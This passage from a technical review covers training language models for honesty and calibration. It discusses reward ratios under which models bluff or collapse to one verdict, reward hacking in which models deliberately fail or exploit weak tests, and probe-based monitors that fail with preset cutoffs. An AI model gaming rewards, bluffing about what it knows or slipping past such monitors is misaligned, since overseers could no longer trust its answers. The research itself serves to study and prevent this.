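Training on buggy programs alone sets κ to zero, which explains why the one run trained that way had no dip. At step 10, the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when it was trained on the full set. But leaving out the working programs doesn't solve the problem, because by step 30 the coder called every working program buggy too.

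### Why a higher payoff can backfire

Updates on buggy programs also affect what the model says about working ones. If r is very large, their push towards "buggy" outweighs the opposing push from working programs, and the model starts to call working programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov used gradients measured before training to estimate that this happens above a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. They then trained each model once at a pr/b of 2 and once at 3.

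| Model and pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy, lowest during training | Buggy programs called buggy, at the end | Working programs called correct, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | – | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 3% | 100% |
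| 1.25 | 7% | 49% | 94% |
| 1.60 | 24% | 58% | 86% |
| 2.00 | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 72% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models caught most bugs but called only 45% and 52% of working programs correct. An audit that tested only buggy programs would have rated these runs the most honest. These models do have a ceiling, but each was tested at only two ratios, so it could lie anywhere between 2 and 3.

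The test set contains equal numbers of buggy and working programs, so the average of the last two columns is the model's overall accuracy. In every run above 1, accuracy ended between 68% and 77%, close to the starting values of 73% and 70%. Changing the payoff mostly made the models more willing to give one verdict or the other, and did little to improve their ability to tell the two kinds of program apart.

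On code, the ceiling of about 2.2 is just above the ratio of 2.1 needed to avoid the dip, so almost no payoff avoids both problems. On Datalog, the right verdict on derivable goals earns more than b, so the ceiling is near 4, and runs with ratios up to 3 showed little harm. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend a ratio above 1 by some margin but below the ceiling. They also tested starting with a high ratio and lowering it later (see the section on training in sequence).

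### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that answers "derivable" every time might have lost the ability to tell what is derivable from what is not. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. They trained it on the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

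The probe still separated derivable from underivable goals, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores for underivable goals had shifted, so its original cutoff labelled 55–98% of them derivable. In the runs that ended honest, the same cutoff was still 91–99.6% accurate. On three-level problems, where the probe was already less accurate, AUROC after collapse was 0.90 to 0.95.

The models therefore still represented the distinction internally, though their answers did not reflect it, which supports calling the behaviour a bluff. This isn't proof of deliberate deception, because a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Because of the shift, a monitor that uses such a probe with a cutoff chosen before training can fail in exactly the runs that collapse.

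### How far the rule reaches

The models in these experiments had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. All of the code runs and most of the runs that mark the thresholds used a single seed. The theory also replaces the gradient inner products between individual programs with an average for each kind of pair.

A more immediate limit is that all these runs used mean-centred advantages, whereas standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation σ. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model with this division, but they calculate that in the two-level Datalog model it would lower the threshold from pr/b = 1 to about 0.77, the point where r equals b. Just above that point, r and b differ only slightly in a group whose attempts all succeed, but dividing by the group's tiny σ turns that difference into a strong push for honesty.

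On hard problems, the division can do the opposite. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for correctness with a second, easier reward. In groups without a correct answer, the division gives the easier reward full strength, however small its weight. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, where the easier reward was a bonus for negative final answers, lowering its weight delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

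Their theory supports the basic comparison. If two rewards are equal and the model can earn one for certain but the other only sometimes, GRPO converges to the certain one regardless of how the model behaved at first. This is the case r = b, where pr/b is p. They also saw the collapse in a 30-billion-parameter model, much larger than those Bottman and Oblomkov tested.

The starting ratio can be a very poor predictor of the result of training, as one run shows. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a negative one. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 7.6% of test problems in at least one of four attempts, so the expected reward for an honest attempt was at most about 0.07, less than the certain 0.1. After training, it solved 61.6% of the problems within four attempts, almost as many as with the correctness reward alone (63.4%). It had rarely given negative answers at the start, which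 probably left it time to improve. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B collapsed under the same reward.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar boundary while trying to teach models a safe fallback, such as abstaining. Success earned a reward of 1, the fallback earned c, and an error earned 0. In a maze task with a small neural network, a standard policy-gradient method learned a useful policy only when c was below the network's success rate. At every value of c they tried from 0.3 upwards, the network soon took the fallback every time. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model did the same on mathematics with c = 0.4.

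They attribute the trap to vanishing gradients. Once a model almost always takes the fallback, successes are too rare for training to reverse the habit. They avoided the collapse with an objective based on the logarithm of the success probability, which keeps the gradient towards success strong even when successes are rare. The pr/b rule therefore describes training on expected reward and may not hold for other objectives.

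Predictions from the starting model have also had some success with other kinds of cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied models that exploit weak tests while a stronger checker audits some of their answers. At the start of each run, they calculated the sum of the cheating answers' advantages. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this sum correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating, but its size did not show which auditing scheme would work best.

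Timing is even harder to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and noted when at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Some models that cheated more before training took longer to reach that point. For the same starting model, the timing also varied with the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem, the learning rate and chance.

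## Testing whether the gradients conflict

A reward can favour honesty and still produce updates that make a model less honest, as happened in Bottman and Oblomkov's code-judging runs. A developer can check for this in a given run by comparing the task gradient with the honesty gradient. Developers can't settle this from theory alone. Three recent analyses of calibration reach three different conclusions, mostly because they define confidence differently.

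### A proof of conflict

Ma and colleagues prove that the two gradients conflict in an overconfident model. They consider a single prompt and the answers y a model might give. R(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and φ(y) is the model's confidence in that answer, between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy a = E[R] and mean confidence c = E[φ] are averages over its own answers. The calibration objective is to minimise a loss ℓ(c, a), such as the squared error (c − a)².

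The proof assumes that the model is overconfident (c > a) and that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so that Cov(R, φ) > 0. It has four steps:

1. Write g(y) for ∇log π(y|x). The policy-gradient formula gives ∇a = E[(R − a)g] and ∇c = E[(φ − c)g].
2. Apply the chain rule to the loss. Because c is above a, the loss grows with c, so improving calibration means moving along −∇c, multiplied by the positive slope ∂ℓ/∂c.
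3. Take the inner product of ∇a and ∇c in the Fisher metric, which measures a parameter change by how much it alters the model's output probabilities. The result is Cov(R, φ).
4. The inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is therefore −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ), which is negative.

Intuitively, one way to lower a model's mean confidence is to make its most confident answers rarer, and those answers are right more often than the rest.

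Step 3 also assumes that the model can change the probability of each answer independently. A real network can't, because its answers share parameters. The inner product then depends only on the parts of R and φ that the network can act on in one small step, and the correlation between those parts may differ from the correlation between R and φ.

The assumption that confidence tracks correctness can also fail, as it did in Damani and colleagues' model, whose stated confidence was uninformative after task-only training. If confidence is also uninformative among the answers to a single prompt, the covariance is about zero, and so is the conflict. On this theory, making a model less sure should barely reduce its accuracy if it is equally sure of everything.

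### What happens when the target moves

The more serious problem is in step 2. The calibration loss depends on accuracy as well as confidence, but the proof differentiates only the confidence and treats accuracy as a constant. The following calculation is original and does not come from Ma and colleagues or any other cited work. With squared loss, differentiating both terms gives a calibration gradient of −2(c − a)(∇c − ∇a). Its inner product with the accuracy gradient is

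−2(c − a)(Cov(R, φ) − Var(R)).

This is never negative under overconfidence. For a model with accuracy a, Var(R) is a(1 − a), and Cov(R, φ) is a(1 − a) times the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the covariance cannot exceed the variance.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.89, the covariance between confidence and correctness is 0.024, and the variance of correctness is 0.24. If the target is held constant, the inner product is −2 × 0.49 × 0.024 ≈ −0.024. If the target can change, it is −2 × 0.49 × (0.024 − 0.24) ≈ +0.212. The sign changes because a small step along the accuracy gradient raises accuracy ten times as much as it raises mean confidence, which narrows the gap between them.

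Each version measures something different. If a training program computes the target from sampled answers and then treats it as a constant, the calibration term pushes against accuracy. But measured calibration error will fall as accuracy rises, as it did in several of the baseline runs described earlier.

Even with a constant target, an equally weighted calibration term slows learning by only about a tenth in this example. The task term raises accuracy at a rate of 0.24, and the calibration term lowers it at a rate of 0.024. The calibration term would need about ten times the weight of the task term to make accuracy fall.

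Ma and colleagues support the theorem with accuracy scores and do not report measured inner products. In their runs with Qwen3-8B, adding a Brier penalty to the reward lowered average accuracy over five mathematics test sets from 57.4% to 56.5% when both models had to state their confidence. This drop is much smaller than the one on AIME 2024 alone. The smaller drop is consistent with a gradient conflict, but also with noise or a poorly chosen weight on the penalty. They use the theorem to motivate training the answer and the confidence on separate outputs, which a later section covers.

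### A proof of agreement

*C²GSPG* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It adds a calibration term to a policy gradient and proves that, when rewards are either 1 or 0, the two terms always push each answer in the same direction.

They define an answer's confidence, c, as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't automatically count as unconfident. Calibration then means matching c to the answer's reward, r. Let m be the average reward of the rollout group. Up to positive factors, the task term multiplies the answer's gradient by r − m, and the calibration term multiplies it by r − c. Since m and c both lie between 0 and 1, r − m and r − c are both positive for a right answer and both negative for a wrong one.

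The proof is correct for each answer taken alone, but it doesn't show that the total gradients agree. Take a rollout group of five, with two right answers at confidence 0.95 and three wrong ones at 0.85. The method's full formulas give these multipliers:

| Answer | Task term | Calibration term, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +12.0 | +1.0 |
| Wrong | −2.7 | −5.7 |

The signs match in both rows, but the totals can still conflict. If all five answers are so similar that their gradients are identical, the average multiplier is +3.2 for the task term and −3.0 for the calibration term, so the totals point in opposite directions. If the right answers share one gradient and the wrong answers share another of equal length, the totals conflict whenever the cosine similarity between those two gradients is above about 0.43.

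*BPPO* (2026) measured gradients of answers to the same prompt during GRPO training, keeping only the largest entries of each gradient. Pairs of right answers had similar gradients, as did pairs of wrong answers, while the similarity between right and wrong answers was low and negative. This could support either agreement or conflict between the total gradients, depending on whether the measured gradients include the advantage. If they leave it out, right and wrong answers affect different parameters, which favours agreement. If they include it, as the gradient of a GRPO loss does, opposite advantages would be enough to make the similarity negative, and the underlying gradients would overlap.

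Liu and colleagues also found a trade-off in their own experiments. On six mathematics test sets, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had these average scores as the weight on the calibration term increased:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8% | 0.501 |
| C²GSPG, weight 0.01 | 44.6% | 0.491 |
| C²GSPG, weight 0.1 | 44.3% | 0.481 |
| C²GSPG, weight 0.5 | 43.4% | 0.464 |

The C²GSPG paper argues that the calibration term acts like a higher learning rate, so a large weight makes the steps too big. Training with a large weight and a lower learning rate would test this, since accuracy should recover if the explanation is right. Accuracy drops by 1.2 points from the smallest weight to the largest, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points over five trials. Even the largest weight left the model badly overconfident. The comparison with GRPO is less informative about calibration, because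 C²GSPG also changes the task term.

With partial credit, the two terms can disagree even about a single answer. Suppose an answer earns 0.18, its group averages 0.10 and the model's confidence in it is 0.90. The task term makes the answer more likely because it beat the average, while the calibration term makes it less likely because 0.18 is below 0.90. Liu and colleagues switch off the calibration term for such answers and also rescale rewards towards 0 and 1. On logic puzzles with partial credit, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 63% with neither change, 68% with only the rescaling, 70% with only the calibration term switched off for such answers, and 79% with both. These averages have standard deviations of 7 to 14 points, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

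### What GRPO's advantages leave out

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measure only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. Their measure, AUC, is AUROC calculated separately for each question and averaged. A model can have a perfect AUC and still be overconfident on every question.

GRPO's advantages ignore confidence, and Wang and colleagues show what this amounts to. If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by σ, its gradient is the same as that of the following average over pairs of answers from a fixed sample:

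E[(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(R₁ − R₂)],

where ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token. GRPO therefore tries to widen the average gap between right and wrong answers. That may sound like what good ranking needs, but a few large gaps can raise the average while most pairs stay in the wrong order. Gaps of +3, −0.1 and −0.1 average +0.93 with only one pair in the right order. Three gaps of +0.1 average much less and put every pair in the right order.

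Wang and colleagues prove that maximising the average gap does not guarantee the best AUC. This is weaker than their claim that the resulting misalignment is inevitable, because it doesn't show that the gradients for accuracy and AUC have a negative inner product, or that AUC must fall. AUC did fall as accuracy rose in their GRPO runs, which they attribute to growing confidence in both right and wrong answers.

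The proposed remedy, CAPO, gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order, where the wrong answer has a higher average log-probability than the right one. A right answer's advantage is a sum over the wrong answers in its group. Each wrong answer contributes 1/(1 + e^(d/τ)), where d is the right answer's average log-probability minus the wrong one's. With τ = 0.5, a pair in the right order with d = 0.4 contributes 0.31, and a pair in the wrong order with d = −0.4 contributes 0.69. CAPO also discards right answers to which the starting model gave very low probability, because they are probably lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it gave very high probability, because they are probably near misses.

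On AIME 2025, CAPO reached an AUC of 0.78 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.79 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for GRPO. Its accuracy was about equal to GRPO's or better. Discarding suspicious answers did not improve ordinary GRPO's AUC, but CAPO's accuracy stalled or fell without this step. At least on mathematics at this scale, then, a model can get better at ranking its answers without solving fewer problems.

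The three analyses are compatible once their definitions are side by side:

| Analysis | Confidence | Calibration means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Average over all answers to a prompt | Matching the prompt's accuracy | Conflict if the model is overconfident and the target is constant |
| Liu and colleagues | Geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities | Matching that answer's own reward | Same direction for each answer, but not necessarily in total |
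| Wang and colleagues | Average log-probability per token | Ranking right answers above wrong ones | Task training does not guarantee improvement |

In the first analysis, each answer's confidence is fixed, so the model can lower its average confidence only by choosing different answers. In the second, the confidence is the answer's own probability, so making right answers more likely improves both accuracy and calibration. Neither analysis perfectly fits stated confidence, because a model can often write a different number after the same answer and so improve its calibration without changing its accuracy.

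A calibration objective may also be neutral towards accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) analyses a reward that is based on agreement among sampled answers and never directly rewards switching from a wrong answer to a right one. Confidence can therefore become informative while accuracy stagnates or falls. In such a run, accuracy could fall because the task signal is too weak, even if the calibration term never opposes it.

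### A test that needs only rewards

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a test that needs no gradients. Suppose training combines several rewards into one score s. Their covariance law states that a small step to increase s changes the average of reward r by

η × Cov(r, s),

where the covariance is over answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The reward rises if high-scoring answers tend to earn more of it, and falls if they tend to earn less.

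A step that increases s while staying close to the current model multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηs), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For small η, each probability changes by a factor of about 1 + η(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. Multiplying by r and summing over answers gives the covariance. Like Ma and colleagues' proof, this derivation assumes each answer's probability can change independently. Lu and Jiang extend the result to clipped methods such as GRPO, provided clipping removes only a small part of the update.

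For a weighted sum of a task reward R and an honesty reward H, accuracy rises when

w_task × Var(R) + w_honesty × Cov(R, H) > 0.

Under the Brier reward, for example, the overconfident model above gets an H of −0.0025 for a right answer and −0.7225 for a wrong one. The covariance is 0.24 × 0.72 ≈ +0.17, so the honesty reward helps accuracy. If training succeeds and the model states 0.4 on every answer, a right answer earns −0.36 and a wrong one −0.16, and the covariance becomes −0.048. The conflict therefore appears only after the model has become calibrated. With equal weights, the sum of the task and honesty terms is still positive (0.24 − 0.048), and accuracy would fall only if honesty had more than five times the weight of the task.

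A single measurement at the start of training would miss this change. Ma and colleagues' theorem also does not directly explain accuracy losses under a Brier reward, because the theorem compares averages over a prompt, but the Brier reward scores each answer separately and, in this example, favours right answers while the model is overconfident.

### When neither test gives a warning

Lu and Jiang found that objectives can get worse even when their gradients don't conflict strongly. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on rewards such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, combined in several ways. In 19 of 30 runs on competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. Yet in the three models where they compared gradients, the cosine similarities between objectives were mostly zero or positive and drifted towards zero.

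They also checked that combining the rewards caused the drop. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 54% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone, but at 36% when trained on all three rewards with equal weights. In the combined runs, its answers shrank to about 113 tokens on average, compared with 505 under the accuracy reward alone. Many training steps that each do little harm could plausibly add up to answers too short to solve the problems. None of these rewards measured honesty, but a reward for "I don't know" could shorten answers in the same way.

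Covariance also missed some declines. On a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%, although the average covariance was positive and almost no prompt had a negative one. The test worked better on an instruction-following task, where covariance for the length-based helpfulness reward was negative on 42% of prompts and that reward fell by 0.04. The average covariance was still slightly positive, so an audit should report the share of negative prompts as well as the average.

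Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law predicting only the next step. The law also treats each prompt separately, so it can't detect an update on one prompt that changes behaviour on another, and this limitation may matter more for honesty. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code run at pr/b = 1.25, the covariance between honest verdicts and reward was positive on buggy programs, yet updates on working programs temporarily drove honest verdicts to zero. A gradient comparison can detect this kind of interference if it includes both kinds of program.

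### A measuring protocol

Reward covariance is the best place to start, since the training program already has both rewards. It is the covariance between the task and honesty rewards within each prompt's rollout group, averaged over prompts. The honesty reward needs its own column in the log, because the combined score doesn't show how the two rewards vary together. Lu and Jiang keep a moving average because a single batch is noisy, and they describe the added overhead as negligible.

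The size of an objective's covariance with the combined score also matters, because a small positive value leaves little protection against noise or interference from other prompts. On grade-school mathematics, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 after it levelled off.

Gradients cost more. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, provide a usable recipe, although they developed it to choose training problems. They estimate how an update on one problem would affect performance on a trusted set of up to 200 problems, with 16 fresh answers to each. That is about 2% of the answers in one of their training rounds. An honesty audit can adapt the method as follows:

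1. Save a checkpoint and sample fresh answers from it. Old answers describe a model that no longer exists, so each new checkpoint needs new ones.
2. Score every answer separately for the task and for honesty. Subtract each group's mean reward, and calculate one gradient per objective without clipping or a KL penalty.
3. Repeat this on several separate batches of problems, drawn from the same mixture as the training data.
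4. Calculate the inner product between the task gradient from one batch and the honesty gradient from another.
5. Report the cosine similarity for the whole model and for each layer.

Step 2 leaves out the division by σ because the division can itself change the gradient's direction. Yang and colleagues prove that, for 1-or-0 rewards, it changes the length of a problem's expected gradient but not its direction. Even then, it can change the direction of the total gradient, because it changes how much each problem contributes. They also give a counterexample for rewards that take other values, as a Brier reward does. If the planned run will divide by σ, it's worth repeating the measurement with the division. If the sign changes, the division is at least part of the source of the conflict.

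Step 4 uses different batches for the two gradients. If both came from the same answers, their inner product would include a term for each answer paired with itself. Under C²GSPG every one of those terms is positive, so gradients from a small sample could appear to agree even if the expected gradients conflict.

Noise also pulls cosines towards zero, which can make a real conflict look negligible. The repeated batches allow a correction. Let t₁ and t₂ be task gradients from two batches, and h₁ and h₂ honesty gradients. The corrected cosine is

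(t₁ · h₂) / √((t₁ · t₂)(h₁ · h₂)),

with each inner product averaged over many pairs of batches. Suppose that, with all gradients scaled to the same length, two task gradients have an average inner product of 0.30, two honesty gradients 0.10, and a task and an honesty gradient −0.05. The corrected cosine is −0.05/√0.03 ≈ −0.29, a much stronger conflict than −0.05 suggests. If the honesty gradients barely agree with each other, the sample is too small to support any conclusion. Resampling whole batches gives a margin of error.

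The breakdown by layer matters because agreement in some layers can cancel conflict in others. A layer with a tiny gradient may have a strongly negative cosine but almost no effect, so each layer's inner product should appear beside its cosine. The layers' inner products add up to the total inner product, so they show which layers the conflict comes from.

Gradient length also changes during training. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, found that conflicting parameter updates became smaller and fewer as reinforcement learning converged. They studied models trained separately on different tasks and then merged, so the result may not apply to two rewards in one run. Still, the inner product may shrink late in training only because both gradients have become shorter.

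Most optimizers rescale each parameter's step, which can change the sign of the inner product. The gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2) from the earlier example have an inner product of −1. If the optimizer takes steps four times as large in the second parameter, the effect of a task step on honesty becomes −3 + 8 = +5. The Fisher metric in Ma and colleagues' theorem also rescales directions, so an ordinary cosine cannot confirm or refute the theorem by itself. For a practical decision, the developer should take the inner product of the honesty gradient with the step the optimizer would actually take.

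A direct check is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy for a few small steps on the task reward alone, and measure how its honesty changes on fresh problems. Repeating the test with the honesty reward shows how that reward affects accuracy. If these results contradict the gradient estimate, they are more trustworthy than the estimate, as long as the change exceeds the margin of error.

Together, the covariance between the two rewards and the gradient comparison help to separate a problem in the reward from one in the shared parameters:

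| Reward covariance | Gradient inner product | Likely explanation | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | The rewards favour different answers to the same prompt | Change the honesty reward or its weight |
| Positive | Negative | Updates interfere through shared parameters | Projection, separate outputs or separate phases |
| Negative | Positive | Shared parameters offset the disagreement for now | Measure again at later checkpoints |
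| Positive | Positive | No conflict in the next small step | If accuracy still falls, check answer length and the learning rate |

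## Adding an honesty term to the reward and choosing its weight

When the task reward and the honesty objective favour different answers, the most direct remedy is to change the reward. Damani and colleagues do this by subtracting a Brier penalty, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). At a stated confidence of q, the rewards are:

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q²

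wrong answer: −q²

As the first section showed, a model gets the highest average score under this reward by reporting its confidence honestly. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p² on average, so an honest model always raises its average score by becoming more accurate.

However, at a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, whereas under the plain task reward it is always 1. An overconfident model states high confidence on every question, so at first the penalty nearly doubles the difference. Once the model has learned to state low confidence on hard questions, it learns much less about the task from them.

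On a hard question, differences in confidence can outweigh the difference between right and wrong. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is right. The right answer and six wrong ones have a stated confidence of 0.1, and the other wrong answer has 0.5. The right answer gets a reward of 0.19, the six wrong answers get −0.01 each, and the overconfident one gets −0.25. Training then pushes harder against the stated confidence of 0.5 than towards the right answer.

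Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, would cancel the factor 2q if every answer stated the same confidence. Damani and colleagues leave out that division, so in their runs the signal stays weaker on hard questions.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Two thirds of these were missing one or both of the paragraphs that contain the answer, so the model could not reliably answer many of them. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with correctness-only training.

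Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the reasoning about uncertainty that the RLCR prompt also asks for. When the researchers asked the task-only model for the same reasoning, its ECE fell only to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without that reasoning. The correctness term is also essential, because a model trained on the squared-error penalty alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which gets a perfect calibration score.

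### Whether the penalty costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues report in their conference abstract that calibration improves with "no loss in accuracy". Ma and colleagues reran the method and report a trade-off. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also found one when they reran it on three models trained on mathematics.

| Source | Model | Test questions | Task reward only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
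| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics sets | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics sets | 66.6% | 66.0% |
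| | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Six mathematics sets | 59.5% | 52.1% |

RLCR scores lower in all eight rows, by less than a point in six of them. The small differences mean little individually. For example, the HotpotQA figures come from 1,000 questions, so each has a margin of error of about three points. But eight differences in the same direction suggest that RLCR does lower scores slightly, even though some of the comparisons share models and test sets. The drop can sometimes be large, as it is for the distilled Llama model.

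The trade-off looks worst in Ma and colleagues' AIME 2024 result, where RLCR scored 32.8% against GRPO's 40.0%, the gap of about two problems mentioned earlier. But RLCR did better on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems (90.2% against 88.0%), and on both years of the AMC, another school competition. Its lead on MATH-500 amounts to 11 problems, while its losses on AIME 2024 and 2025 total between three and four, so the RLCR model solved more problems overall than the GRPO model.

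The choice of baseline affects the measured gap more than AIME does. RLCR is 0.9 points behind the GRPO model when both state their confidence, but 3.9 points behind when the GRPO model gets the ordinary prompt. The smaller figure is the right one for a developer who needs a stated confidence anyway, and the larger is right for one who could do without it.

Ma and colleagues' results on programming are stronger evidence that the honesty term lowers task performance. RLCR scored lower than GRPO on all three code test sets, by 5.3, 3.0 and 1.3 points. Outside the training domain, the evidence slightly favors the honesty term. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA-trained model gained 2.3 points over task-only training on other question sets, though their mathematics-trained model lost 1.6. On questions outside mathematics, Lee and Lee's two newer models gained 3.8 and 1.7 points, and their Qwen2.5-7B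 lost 1.6.

Lee and Lee propose a modified reward that recovers some of the lost accuracy. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalises a mismatch between the two when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Accuracy on the mathematics sets rose to 56.5%, 66.1% and 56.7% for the three models. But the extra terms also encourage a model to understate its confidence. If both have a weight of 1, a model that is right half the time gets the highest average reward by stating an answer confidence of 0.4.

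### Choosing the scoring rule

RLCR gives correctness and the Brier penalty equal weight. If the penalty has weight k instead, a right answer earns 1 − k + 2kq more than a wrong one at the same confidence q. Any positive k still makes honest confidence the best choice. Setting k to 0.5 keeps the gap at 0.5 or more, even on the hardest questions, but weakens the incentive for calibration.

A k above 1 is dangerous because, at low confidence, a right answer then earns less than a wrong one. At k = 2, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right earns most by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They prove that, for proper scoring rules in general, a reward is safe if a right answer never earns less than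 a wrong one at the same confidence.

The logarithmic score fails this test. It adds k ln q to the reward for a right answer and k ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, and the first term has no lower limit. At k = 1, the model gets more reward by failing deliberately whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small game where the model had to guess the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities. Accuracy fell to zero with the logarithmic score but reached 34.4% with the Brier score. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It scored 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

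Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a range of rewards on four datasets, without dividing by σ. The table gives accuracy on the medium-difficulty questions from two of these datasets, DeepMath (mathematics problems) and a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The second column, calculated from their formulas, gives the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.1. This difference is also the rate at which an honest model's expected reward grows with accuracy when the model is right 10% of the time.

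| Reward | Gap at confidence 0.1 | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| Logarithmic, k ≈ 0.19 | 0.59 | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Lenient on overconfidence | 0.33 | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| Brier, k = 1 (RLCR) | 0.20 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Lenient on underconfidence | 0.14 | 36.1% | 41.6% |
| Brier–logarithmic hybrid | 0.11 | 22.6% | 40.0% |
| Brier, k = 2 | −0.60 | 0.0% | 23.2% |
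| Logarithmic, k = 1 | −1.20 | 0.0% | 6.2% |

In theory, rewards with a negative gap give the model an incentive to fail, and on the modified HotpotQA it did fail more often. With k = 2, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones, so the model gave up mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong anyway. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. On Big-Math, however, the Brier penalty with k = 2 lowered accuracy by less than half a point at every difficulty level. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs.

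They describe the safe rewards as keeping accuracy largely similar to correctness-only training. On three datasets, all of these rewards did stay within three points of it. But on DeepMath the hybrid, which passes the safety test, lost 13 to 20 points, depending on difficulty. The test identifies which policy earns the most reward in the end, and a model may never reach that policy if right answers to hard questions barely raise its reward. The DeepMath column fits this explanation, since accuracy falls roughly as the gap shrinks. This is a correlation in one small model, but it is a reason to check the gap at low confidence before training on hard problems.

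The choice of rule also affects whether the remaining miscalibration is toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues order the safe rewards by whether they penalise a slight overstatement less or more than an equal understatement. The trained models mostly followed that order, and correctness-only training produced the most overconfidence. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers disturbed the measurements. A reward that is lenient on underconfidence could suit an application where overstatement is especially harmful, but it loses some of the task signal on hard questions.

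For most runs, the evidence best supports a Brier penalty with a weight of at most 1. The logarithmic score with k ≈ 0.19 also preserved accuracy, and it is safe as long as the training program keeps stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203.

### Choosing a weight for abstention

A reward for abstention needs a different calculation, because no output can be both a right answer and an abstention. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs on one question are right guesses, 30% are wrong guesses and 40% are abstentions. The task reward R is 1 for a right answer, the honesty reward H is 1 only for an abstention, and training uses the score R + wH.

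By the covariance law from the previous section, a small training step raises a reward if that reward has a positive covariance with the score. Here Var(R) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and Var(H) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Since no output earns both rewards, Cov(R, H) = −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12. This gives two conditions:

accuracy rises if 0.21 − 0.12w > 0, so w < 1.75

abstention rises if 0.24w − 0.12 > 0, so w > 0.5

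Between 0.5 and 1.75, right answers and abstentions both become more common, and wrong guesses become less common. The lower limit is the model's accuracy when it attempts the question, here 30 out of 60, because abstention becomes more common only if it earns more than an average attempt.

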